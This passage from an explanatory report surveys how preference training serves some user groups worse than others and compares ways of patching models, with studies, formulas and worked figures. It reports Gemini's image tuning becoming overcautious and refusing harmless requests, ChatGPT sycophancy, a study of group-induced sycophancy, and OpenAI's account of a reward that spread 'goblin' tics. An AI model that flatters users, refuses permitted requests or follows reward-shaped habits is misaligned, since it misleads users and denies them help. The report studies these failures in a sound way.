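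If hidden context acts like ordinary noise, causing variation that is independent and has the same distribution for every response, the reward model generally still ranks responses by average benefit. That condition fails when a group consistently dislikes one kind of response.

The comparison with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also treats RLHF as a Borda-like vote, but it reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates. A language model can produce a vast range of responses, many of them close variants, and the model changes while developers collect the data. The three-response example shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does in a product.

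To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single score with a distribution. In the simpler version of their method, the model gives each response a mean score μ and a spread σ, and training fits both to the comparisons. The fraction of the variation that the visible text accounts for is

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + E[σ²])

where the variance and the average are over responses. A low r² suggests that something outside the text affects the choices. They tested it on the Anthropic data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With the two kinds of comparison kept apart, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. With both mixed together and the instructions hidden, it dropped to 0.53.

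A developer can use this method to look for conflicts without knowing the groups in advance, by reading the responses with the widest spread. It does not show who disagrees or why. No fixed value of r² signals a problem, since it was already 0.53 for harmlessness alone in the other version of the method. Also, the hidden factor in the test was the raters' instructions, which probably differ more sharply than most groups of users do. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that when differences among raters go unrecorded, developers need preferences among three responses rather than two. In the story example, a full ranking from each rater would show the two camps at once.

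### Evidence that training affects groups unevenly

A gap between groups can also arise when the reward is accurate and the groups' preferences don't conflict. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine open models at successive stages of training, all from the Llama 2 and Mistral families of 2023. In one test, the models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and had to guess the word. Before chat training, accuracy was similarly low in all three dialects, at 5 to 8%. Chat training improved accuracy in all three, but most in American English, and the gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1.

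All three groups of speakers want the same thing here, a correct guess. Most of the gap in accuracy between them appeared during supervised fine-tuning. In one case, this stage raised accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian and 20.3 for Indian, and the later preference training changed little. Repairing the reward model would therefore not address the main source of the gap.

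The language results suggest that missing data is another cause. No model became significantly worse at reading comprehension in any of the nine languages tested, even though the developers had aimed at English. But on a question-answering test, every chat model got worse in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%. Ryan and colleagues found only 71 Bengali examples among more than a million in one fine-tuning set, and none in another.

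On matters of opinion, people in different countries do disagree. On 245 survey questions, chat training moved the models' answers towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Before this training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5% closer to Nigerian answers than to American ones, and afterwards they were 3.5% closer to American ones. The shift relative to Germany or Australia was not significant.

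Evidence that a reward model is biased against a group does not show that the bias reached users. Ryan and colleagues found that Starling, an open reward model, ranked countries much as Americans do in opinion polls, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.93. But the chat model trained with it did not pick up that ranking and stayed close to its base model, probably because such questions were rare in its training. Ryan and colleagues compared released models, which are now old, and did not retrain any, so they could not isolate the effect of single changes.

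Newer work shows that even the direction of a change can depend on the measure. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a values survey of 2,012 people in Singapore. They told seven small open models to answer as, for example, a typical Singaporean who is Chinese and Buddhist, and fine-tuned them on the most common answers of 50 such groups. They tested the models on 48 combinations of traits left out of training. The study used supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, and measured how well a model imitates a group, which is different from how well it serves the group's members.

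Accuracy rose by an average of 17.4 points, from 45%. Tan and colleagues measured the gap between groups by dividing the difference between the best and worst groups' figures by the larger figure. The gap in accuracy narrowed from 0.240 to 0.179, but the gap in error size, which takes into account how far off each wrong answer was, widened by 0.056.

The gap widened only relative to the errors that remained. Among the groups defined by age and ethnicity, the largest average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 and the smallest from 0.232 to 0.145. Every group improved, and the absolute difference between the largest and smallest errors narrowed slightly, from 0.081 to 0.070, but it rose from 26% to 33% of the largest error. Whether fine-tuning made things less fair for these groups therefore depends on whether absolute or relative differences matter more. Malays aged 55 to 64 gained the least,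 although they started with the second-lowest accuracy of these 13 groups and the training data included the same number of questions for each group.

In other cases a group ends up worse off in absolute terms. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, tested seven ways to adapt a model to each user's sensitivity to toxic language without retraining it. They estimated that sensitivity from the user's past ratings in PRISM. An automatic classifier then scored the toxicity of each new response, and the error was the gap between that score and the score of the response the user had liked best. All seven methods reduced the error on average, by 28 to 47%, but the gains varied with race and age. For mixed-race users, the method that rewrote prompts produced a larger error than no intervention.

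The method with the largest average gain put a safety instruction and some examples before the prompt. It did little to target the kinds of language each user minded most, and seems to have worked mainly by making all the output milder. A developer could easily mistake such a result for proof that they had understood what a group wants. Diaconescu and colleagues add that their groups differ in size and that nobody asked the users directly about their sensitivities.

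### Coarse labels, small groups and unreliable judges

Demographic labels are convenient for finding gaps but are weak evidence about any one person. Tan and colleagues trained on each group's most common answer and acknowledge that this may silence minorities within the group. Wu and Bodhwani accept labels as a tool for defining and auditing a population, but not as evidence that its members share a viewpoint. For a deployed model, the request or the chosen setting may be a better way to define the group, since a beginner's short story is a better guide to the help its author needs than the author's age.

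Finer groups have the opposite problem, because each contains fewer people. Tan and colleagues required at least 30 survey respondents for each group and question. If half of 30 people choose an answer, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 18 percentage points. Testing many groups also makes false alarms likely. A developer who tests 98 groups at the usual 5% level should expect about five to look different by chance, and should confirm any finding on new conversations. The number of conversations needed depends on how large a loss the developer wants to detect.

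Automatic judges add errors that may vary by group. Diaconescu and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers can react to dialect and identity terms. A classifier that scores one dialect as more toxic would show a gap even if the model treated all users alike. Tan and colleagues checked their language-model judge against three people on 100 comparisons. On overall quality, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.57 against 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was only 0.32 on whether a response sounded authentic for the group, which is where the judge's accuracy matters most for a small group.

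These objections justify checking a finding, but not going back to a single average. One useful check is to include questions on which the groups are known to agree. In the Singapore survey, every group had the same most common answer to 49 of the 214 questions. If a method reports large differences on such questions, they are probably artifacts of the method.

### What a diagnosis has to state

A diagnosis should state which group the model fails, how the developer recognises its members, what share of traffic they account for, and whose judgement counts as correct. It should give the size of the shortfall with a margin of error, and say whether the comparison with other users is absolute or relative. It should also identify the likely cause, whether that is an inaccurate reward, a real conflict between what different users want, missing data or an earlier stage of training, and give the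 evidence against the other candidates.

For the story example, with invented figures, it might read as follows. Beginners who ask for comments on their fiction make up 3% of conversations. In a sample of 400 of these, raters who are beginners themselves found 35% of the responses too harsh, give or take 5 points. Experienced writers found 10% too harsh when they judged responses to requests from writers like themselves. When both sets of raters saw the same responses, the experienced writers preferred the blunt ones, which the reward model had scored highest. The cause is therefore a conflict between the two groups' preferences, and adding more comparisons from beginners would only move the harm to the experienced writers. A patch has to distinguish the two kinds of writer, for instance by letting users choose how blunt the criticism should be. If a second sample showed that beginners disagreed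 with one another about the same responses, the developer would have to redefine the group before training anything.

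## Choosing how to make the patch

A developer who knows whom the model fails and why can correct it in five main ways: add preference data from the group, change the reward signals, train the model to behave differently depending on the group or setting, route some conversations to another model, or put an instruction in the system prompt. The developer also has to decide how much loss to other users to accept for a gain to the group, because this can change which patch looks best.

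### Adding preference data from the group

When a reward model misjudges what a group's members want, the natural patch is to train it on more comparisons from that group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with raters from seven countries in the PRISM collection. The researchers started with an open reward model trained on general preference data and fine-tuned a separate copy on each country's comparisons. Average accuracy on new comparisons from the same country rose from 58.6% to 62.1%. Accuracy rose 9 points for Mexico but fell 2 points for South Africa.

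Patch data need ordinary cases as well as failures, even though the existing reward model already handles the ordinary ones. When Oh and colleagues trained each country's copy of the reward model only on comparisons the original got wrong, average accuracy fell to 46.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was higher on comparisons where a country's raters disagreed with the original model, at 63.0%, against 27.4% after training on all comparisons. The copies had learned what was distinctive about each country but lost much of what its raters shared with everyone else.

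Their best method also concentrated on disagreements, but it gave large ones less influence. It multiplied each comparison's training loss by

W = min( e^((r(y₊) − r(y₋)) / β), 1 )

where r is the original model's score, y₊ is the response the rater preferred, y₋ is the one the rater rejected, and β sets how sharply the weight drops. With β = 1, a comparison in which the original model scores the rejected response one point higher has a weight of 0.37. At three points the weight is 0.05. A tuned version reached 63.4%. The formula treats a large disagreement as a likely error or an extreme opinion, which is risky in a patch. If the reward model is badly wrong about a group, the largest disagreements may be the best evidence of it.

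In that study, each country had its own reward model. If all users share one, training it to fit the new comparisons can make it fit the old ones less well. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT‑4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, and trained a single reward model on mixtures of their comparisons. The table gives the model's accuracy for each group.

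| Majority to minority users in the data | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |

Each row down the table adds minority data. Changing the ratio of majority to minority data from 10:1 to 2:1 doesn't lower the majority's accuracy, but the model still ranks the minority's preferences wrongly more than half the time. Equal amounts raise the minority's accuracy by another 21.6 points and lower the majority's by 6. When preferences conflict, a patch for one group is likely to make the model worse for other users, and here that happened only once the patch began to work. Real users may be less sharply divided than the two that GPT‑4 played.

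This kind of patch is slow to undo. The comparisons are used to train the reward model, which is then used to train the chat model, so deleting the comparisons afterwards doesn't change how the chat model behaves. The developer has to either retrain the chat model or roll everyone back to an earlier version, which also removes the update's other changes.

### Adding or reweighting a reward signal

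A new reward signal suits a failure that the developer can describe and score, such as excessive harshness. It may need no comparisons from the group. The developer can also retrain or replace one signal without changing the others. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) mentions this advantage for rewards built from several parts.

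The signal's main side effect is to change which response scores highest for users who never had the problem. Suppose a blunt comment on a story scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for gentleness, and a softer one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on gentleness, the blunt comment scores higher overall, 0.68 to 0.58. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the softer one ahead, 0.66 to 0.56. Experienced writers then get the softer comment too, unless the developer applies the new weights only to beginners' requests.

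Good weights are also hard to find. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that each signal stops tracking quality at a different point in training, so the best weights depend on how long training lasts. Once the signals are added together, a developer can't tell from the total which of them caused a change. Some signals also conflict, such as one that rewards safe refusals and one that rewards helpfulness.

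A reward signal is as slow to undo as preference data. OpenAI removed the reward behind the goblin metaphors too late to correct GPT‑5.5.

### Making the behaviour depend on the group or setting

If two groups want opposite things, the developer can train the model to treat them differently, using training data that distinguish the groups. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) adds a description of the group to the request, so that the reward becomes r(x ⊕ g, y), where x is the request, g is the group description, y is the response, and ⊕ means joining the two texts. People from different groups can then get different answers to the same question, and neither group has to accept a compromise.

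This only works if the labels are informative. At Apple, Wang, Peters and colleagues trained models to predict which film a user would watch next, with users clustered by their profiles (*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, 2026). Sorting the users at random removed the benefit. The benefit shrank gradually as the team replaced more of the correct labels with random ones.

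Even a correct label can produce the wrong behaviour. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may respond to a demographic label with a stereotype instead of the preferences that people in the group actually report. Members of the group therefore need to judge whether a changed answer is better for them. Wang and colleagues recommend that users be able to see which group the system has put them in, change that group, or opt out. A setting that users choose themselves, such as how blunt criticism should be, largely meets these conditions.

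Some disagreements can be handled without a label. Wu and Bodhwani describe a form of pluralism in which one answer covers the range of views people hold. This could suit a contested political question, but it would make answers longer for everyone.

The side effects to expect are that mislabelled users get the wrong behaviour and that behaviour trained for one setting leaks outside it, as the goblins did. A developer can quickly remove the setting from the product, but the training stays in the weights, so any leak may continue.

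### Gemini's images of people

Google's Gemini showed in February 2024 what can happen when a behaviour lacks the right condition. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the image generator to show a range of people. It did so because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want to see only one ethnicity.

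The tuning did not account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, such as requests for a specific type of person or historical setting. Raghavan also says the model became much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. Google switched off the generation of images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

Raghavan mentions only "tuning" and does not attribute the failure to RLHF. Google had also built in the behaviour before launch, so it was not a patch to a deployed model. The case is evidence that a behaviour suited to some requests can do harm when the developer leaves out the exceptions, but it does not show that a learned reward caused the failure.

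### Routing and temporary instructions

Routing a group's requests to a different model cannot affect other users through shared weights. This kind of patch suits a group that the developer can recognise and already has a better model for. OpenAI has used it in ChatGPT for some sensitive conversations. Users routed by mistake may get worse answers and notice a change in tone or speed. The developer can undo the patch by switching off the routing rule.

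An instruction in the system prompt is the quickest patch to make and remove, but also the least selective. OpenAI used one as an emergency measure against sycophancy in April 2025. Wang and colleagues note that methods of this kind are flexible and need few resources but depend on what the model can already do. For example, an instruction may stop a model from mentioning goblins, but it will not teach the model a new language such as Bengali. An instruction is best used as a stopgap while the developer prepares a more selective patch.

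The table compares the five. Its last column follows from how each patch works and does not report measured times.

| Patch | Best suited to | Side effect to expect | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data from the group | A reward model that misjudges the group | Less accurate rewards for users with other preferences | Slow: return to an earlier version or retrain |
| New or reweighted signal | A failure the developer can score | Different winning answers for everyone, and less influence for other signals | Slow: return to an earlier version or retrain |
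| Behaviour tied to a group or setting | Conflicting preferences | Errors from wrong labels, and leaks from the setting | Quick to hide the setting, slow to remove the training |
| Routing | A recognisable group and a better model for it | Harm to users sent to the wrong model | Quick: switch off the rule |
| System prompt instruction | Urgent failures the model can already avoid | Changed answers wherever the prompt applies | Quick: delete the text |

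### Three patches and three rules

Suppose a developer has three candidate patches for a model that currently fails group A, which makes up 5% of traffic. Group B is everyone else. The developer has measured how often the model gives each group a satisfactory answer with each patch. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Traffic-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40% | 80% | 78.0% |
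| Patch 1 | 42% | 82% | 80.0% |
| Patch 2 | 75% | 76% | 75.95% |
| Patch 3 | 60% | 80% | 79.0% |

A developer who wants the highest average chooses patch 1, although it barely helps the group that needed the correction. One who wants the best result for the worst-off group chooses patch 2, which makes the average worse than it is now. One who wants to help A as much as possible without harming B chooses patch 3. All three have the same measurements but disagree about whose gains and losses count, so better data would not settle their disagreement.

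Of 10,000 conversations, 500 come from user group A and 9,500 from group B. Patch 1 gives 10 more satisfactory answers to A and 190 more to B. Patch 2 gives 175 more to A and 380 fewer to B. Patch 3 gives 100 more to A and leaves B unchanged.

Given these counts, the best patch depends on how much weight a satisfactory answer for someone in A gets relative to one for anyone else. If the weights are equal, patch 1 is best. Patch 3 overtakes patch 1 when the weight for A is more than 2.1 times as large, and patch 2 is best above 5.1 times. A developer patching answers to people in danger could easily defend a weight above five, but one adjusting the tone of story criticism probably could not.

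The third rule also depends on how large a loss to B counts as harm. If the developer tolerates a drop of 4 points, patch 2 becomes acceptable and beats patch 3. Since no test can show a loss of exactly zero, the developer has to set this tolerance, preferably before seeing the results.

The developer can avoid part of the conflict by giving different users different models. Suppose a router sends 90% of A's conversations and, by mistake, 5% of B's to the model with patch 2, and the rest to the current model. If the misrouted conversations are typical of their groups, A's rate is 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 40 = 71.5%, and B's is 0.05 × 76 + 0.95 × 80 = 79.8%. A does far better than with patch 3, and B loses only 0.2 points. The average is 79.4%, which is below patch 1's. This option fails the strict version of the third rule, but a developer who allows B to lose even a quarter of a point would choose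 it.

### Weighted averages in training

A developer can apply one of these rules by training several candidates in the ordinary way and choosing among them. The alternative is to build the rule into the training objective. The simplest such objective is the weighted average from the first section,

J(π) = Σ w_g · J_g(π)

where the developer now sets each group's weight w_g by how much its results should count. In the example, counting A's answers five times as much gives A a weight of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.95), or about 21%.

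A fully trained model can still have sources of training data that deserve more weight. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses how users' welfare changes when a developer gives one source slightly more weight. At the optimum of ordinary RLHF, these changes cancel out on average across the sources, but the change for an individual source need not be zero, as it would be if the weights were the best possible for users.

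A developer also can't avoid choosing a voting rule, because pooling labels already implies one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), some of the work on explicit alternatives is "preprint-level rather than settled practice". In *Differential Voting* (2026), An, Nakshbandi and Du treat the loss function as the voting rule and construct losses for different rules. One of these, Copeland's rule, ranks options by how many others they beat head to head. In the earlier story example, it would choose blunt criticism, whereas the standard reward model chose criticism with encouragement.

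### Putting the worst-off group first

Chakraborty and colleagues instead maximise the reward of whichever group has the least:

max over π of [ min over g of E[ r_g(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

Each group has its own reward model r_g. At every step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the chat model on that group's reward alone. The developer has to specify the number of groups but doesn't need to know in advance who belongs to each. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats. In the experiments, it sorted all the simulated users correctly after four rounds.

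In a small test with GPT‑2, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% were for short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences were compatible, so satisfying the minority did little harm to the majority.

The larger test used Tülu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT‑4 again played the users and also judged how often each trained model beat the starting model. For the first pair, a model trained with a single reward, based on ten times as much majority data as minority data, won 55.1% of the time for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60.0%. But its training users were evenly split between the groups, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward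 trained on equal numbers, which gave win rates of 56.0% and 52.0%. In the other two pairs, MaxMin-RLHF led this equal-data version by 0.8 to 2.9 points. With 50 test prompts, differences that small could be due to chance.

The developer also has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale for the formula's minimum to be meaningful. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores makes no difference within its reward model, where only differences between scores matter, but it could change which group looks worst off.

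Ramesh and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how badly the model fits each group's choices. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO) and minimises the largest group loss:

min over π of [ max over g of L_DPO(π, D_g) ]

D_g is the set of comparisons from group g. In practice, the algorithm gives every group a weight, raises the weight of groups whose losses have been high, and corrects for group size so that groups with little data are not at a disadvantage. If a group's raters often contradict each other, its loss will stay high regardless of training, so the algorithm could keep raising the group's weight without benefiting it.

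Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma‑2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, the preferred response was the country's most common answer and the rejected one was another answer picked at random. Compared with the ordinary version, and averaged over five runs, the method lowered the worst group's loss, raised its accuracy and narrowed the differences between countries. It gave the most weight to the two countries that started with the lowest accuracy.

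In artificial data with groups of equal size but different preferences, the method also beat the ordinary method. Weighting by group size made no difference because the sizes were already equal. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little when the groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. They also warn that it may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they provide a version with a parameter that balances the worst group's performance against the average.

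Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compared the average, the minimum and a method in between. They start from a formula by Park and colleagues that covers the whole range:

Agg(r) = (1/α) · log( (1/N) · Σ e^(α · r_g) )

N is the number of groups. As α falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest group reward, as α approaches 0 it becomes the plain average, and as α rises towards infinity it approaches the highest reward. APPA replaces the single α with a weight for each group and updates the weights during training, based on a running average h_g of the group's past rewards:

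α_g = e^((1 − h_g) / 0.1) / Σ e^((1 − h_k) / 0.1)

The sum runs over all groups k. For two groups with past rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, the weights are 12% and 88%. The better-served group still counts, whereas a strict minimum would ignore it. When the groups' rewards are almost equal, APPA goes back to the plain average.

Srewa and colleagues tested the three rules on two collections of opinion surveys, using three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. APPA improved the worst group's result by up to 28% over averaging, and in most settings it had a better overall result than the minimum rule. The reward measured how closely a model reproduced each group's survey answers, as predicted by another model. It is unknown whether the three rules would rank the same way for open-ended conversations.

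### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

Moskovitz and colleagues deal with over-optimisation by setting a target for each reward signal. They call the value at which raising a signal further starts to lower true quality its proxy point, θ. In their most successful version, training keeps the model as close as possible to where it started while bringing every signal to its proxy point:

minimise KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[ r_i(x, y) ] = θ_i for every signal i

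The algorithm learns a weight for each signal during training. The weight rises while the signal is below its target and falls once the signal is above it. The weight can become negative, which pushes the signal back down. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess a fixed set of weights.

The experiment trained GPT‑2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic text measures stood in for true quality. The two rewards influenced each other, so the best pair of targets differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately, and using that pair gave better results.

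Training to these targets beat standard training with fixed weights when both methods had ten preliminary runs to find their settings. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long. When the targets were 10% too low, quality levelled off at a lower point, and when they were 10% too high, over-optimisation returned. A version that treated the targets as minimums did almost as well, but one that maximised the rewards up to a ceiling did not.

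To find the proxy points, a developer needs at least occasional measurements of true quality, and Moskovitz and colleagues name this requirement as a weakness. A patch would need those measurements for each group, since a signal may stop being useful for one group before another. For example, use of the reassuring phrase should not have increased for anyone except anxious users.

Constraints can also express the rule that selected patch 3:

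maximise J_A(π) subject to J_B(π) ≥ J_B(current model) − t

where t is the loss to B that the developer tolerates. The algorithm would give B more weight whenever its result fell below the limit. Moskovitz and colleagues constrained reward signals and not user groups, so this is an extension of their method that their experiment did not test. It also protects B only as far as the reward measures B's interests correctly.

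### Normalising rewards within each group

Some groups are harder to please, and their rewards are low even when the model does relatively well for them. Wang and colleagues adjust for this in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The "group" in that name is a set of responses to one request. GRPO judges each response by its advantage, which is its reward R minus the average for the set, divided by the set's standard deviation. The personalised version, P‑GRPO, compares it with all past rewards for users with similar preferences:

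A = (R − μ_p) / σ_p

μ_p and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards seen so far for preference group p. Suppose the model writes four responses for a user and each earns 0.5. Standard GRPO learns nothing from them, because none is better than the others. If the user's preference group has averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, P‑GRPO gives all four an advantage of +2 and makes them more likely. In a group that has averaged 0.8, the same responses would have an advantage of −3.

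The main comparison used Qwen3‑8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and film histories from MovieLens. The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served user clusters.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO normalised by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
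| P‑GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Variational preference learning, which infers each user's preferences as a hidden variable, came close to P‑GRPO on accuracy but nearly doubled the original gap, which a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed. Only P‑GRPO's gain over standard GRPO was statistically significant, but its effect on the gap was small. In a separate test in which the model chose among four films, accuracy rose by less, from 63.8% to 65.8%.

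Unlike predicting a film, most requests to a chat model have no correct answer. Wang and colleagues also trained models to write reviews and music descriptions in the style of particular users, and a language-model judge preferred P‑GRPO's texts in every cluster. Wang and colleagues assume that preference groups are known during training and stay the same over time.

Normalisation keeps a hard-to-please group from having too little influence on training, but it does not give priority to the worst-off group. After the adjustment, every group's rewards average about zero, so the training signal no longer shows that one group is at 0.3 and another at 0.8. A developer who wants to close that gap has to add a weight or a constraint and measure the groups' results on the original scale.

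## When a patch spreads to other users and when its effects stay in one group

The training methods above change how much each group's reward counts, but they don't control where the resulting behaviour appears. A behaviour that a developer rewards in one setting can appear in conversations the developer wasn't targeting, as OpenAI's goblin metaphors did. In other cases the behaviour appears only with a few users, and tests on other users won't reveal any harm it causes.

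### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, after the release of GPT‑5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming at the time.

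The increase was bigger with GPT‑5.4, and users noticed it too. This time the company compared ChatGPT's selectable personalities. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of the traffic. The company reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly.

The personality's system prompt explained some of this, since it called for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. But mentions of goblins had been increasing from one model to the next, so staff suspected the training as well. They used Codex to compare the scores of reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of responses to the same task that did not. Because the task was the same, a consistent difference in score pointed to the responses themselves.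 The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not by itself explain the goblins in other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The company concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

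### The five-step loop

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread such a habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the responses it writes during training.
4. The developer reuses some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples and becomes still more likely to use the word.

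The habit can spread beyond the Nerdy setting at two points in this loop. In step 3, the reward changes weights that the model also uses in every other conversation. In step 4, a response written for the Nerdy setting may become an example of how to answer in general.

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much step 4 could matter. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the next model on a random sample of ChatGPT's responses and leaves out the personality prompts that produced them. The new model would use "goblin" everywhere at the average rate for all traffic, which is 0.975 / 0.333, or about 2.9 times, the rate outside the Nerdy setting, even though that setting produced only one response in forty. If the examples kept their prompts, the model could learn to associate the word with the Nerdy setting. OpenAI has not said how it picks responses for reuse or whether the prompts stay attached,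 so this is only an illustration.

A search of GPT‑5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT‑5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT‑5.4 did. This is the best evidence that the habit continued without the personality setting it came from.

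For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction much broader than the original fault. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids the model to mention goblins, pigeons or any other animals or creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request. OpenAI also published a command for users who want the goblins back.

### How well the goblin account holds up

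The company mostly reports relative increases, so it is hard to tell how many users saw the word "goblin". A rise of 175% means the word appeared 2.75 times as often, whether it started in one answer in a thousand or one in a million. Similarly, the 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creature words, but it doesn't measure how strongly.

Two reports of an OpenAI chart disagree about the default personality, which complicates the claim of spread. The chart compares the use of "goblin" in GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4 for each personality. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* says that use fell by 3.2% with the default personality and rose by 3,881.4% with Nerdy. PC Gamer reports the same rise for Nerdy, but also reports rises of 64% for the default, 265% for Friendly and 737% for Quirky, with falls only for Efficient and Professional.

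The two reports can't both be right about the default personality. PC Gamer's 64% is more believable because its list covers more personalities, and because *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* also credits OpenAI with a finding about pretraining data that isn't in the company's text. The −3.2% may be the correct figure for a different personality.

By either number, the default rose far less. If live traffic had behaved like the training samples, the default would also have risen by about 3,881%, or fortyfold. The claim of near-equal growth can therefore hold only for the samples written during training. Both findings could still be correct. GPT‑5.2 may already have absorbed some of the habit, the requests used in training may differ from those users send, or later training may have weakened the habit where no prompt encouraged it.

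In PC Gamer's figures, the habit grew most in the settings that sound most like Nerdy and declined in Efficient and Professional, which call for a plainer tone. The model may have applied what it had learned to similar requests, or the prompts for Efficient and Professional may have left no room for whimsy.

The same figures make it unclear what caused the first rise in goblin mentions. If the Nerdy rate rose fortyfold between GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4 and ended up 78 times as high as elsewhere, it can't have been far above the others in GPT‑5.2. If all other traffic behaved like the default and Nerdy's share of responses stayed the same, Nerdy would have produced less than a tenth of the goblin mentions in GPT‑5.2. So the 175% rise one version earlier was probably spread across ordinary conversations. Transfer from Nerdy training could have caused it, but so could some other reward for playful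 writing.

OpenAI has not reported training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, which it would need to do to establish whether the reward caused mentions of goblins to spread beyond the Nerdy personality. These mentions became rarer in GPT‑5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, but that would have happened even without any spread, because the personality produced two-thirds of them. OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer, whereas The Decoder reports the spread through the feedback loop as established.

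### Training on one group's opinions

In the goblin case, the model could have learned to make the behaviour conditional on a prompt. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied training that offers no such condition. The study adapted models to answer as a particular demographic group would, then measured sycophancy on requests unrelated to the group.

The experiments used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 13 groups of Americans, defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. The training data came from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. A language model turned each survey question into a message a user might send and wrote replies that argued for each possible answer without hedging. In every training pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for a different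 one. Groups being compared, such as men and women, had the same number of pairs.

Zhao and colleagues adapted each model to each group in three ways, which made 156 versions. Prompting added one line naming the user's group to the system prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the preferred replies, and DPO trained it on the preference pairs. Both training methods produced a separate set of added weights for each group.

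The test requests named no group. About a thousand were factual questions, which the researchers also asked in versions where the user tentatively suggested an answer or doubted the right one. Another thousand were questions after which the user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The last 200 were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in each case the community had said yes. The researchers filtered out posts that revealed the author's background. Human raters checked 120 of the remaining posts and could infer the author's politics in only one, but gender in 22 and marital status in 22.

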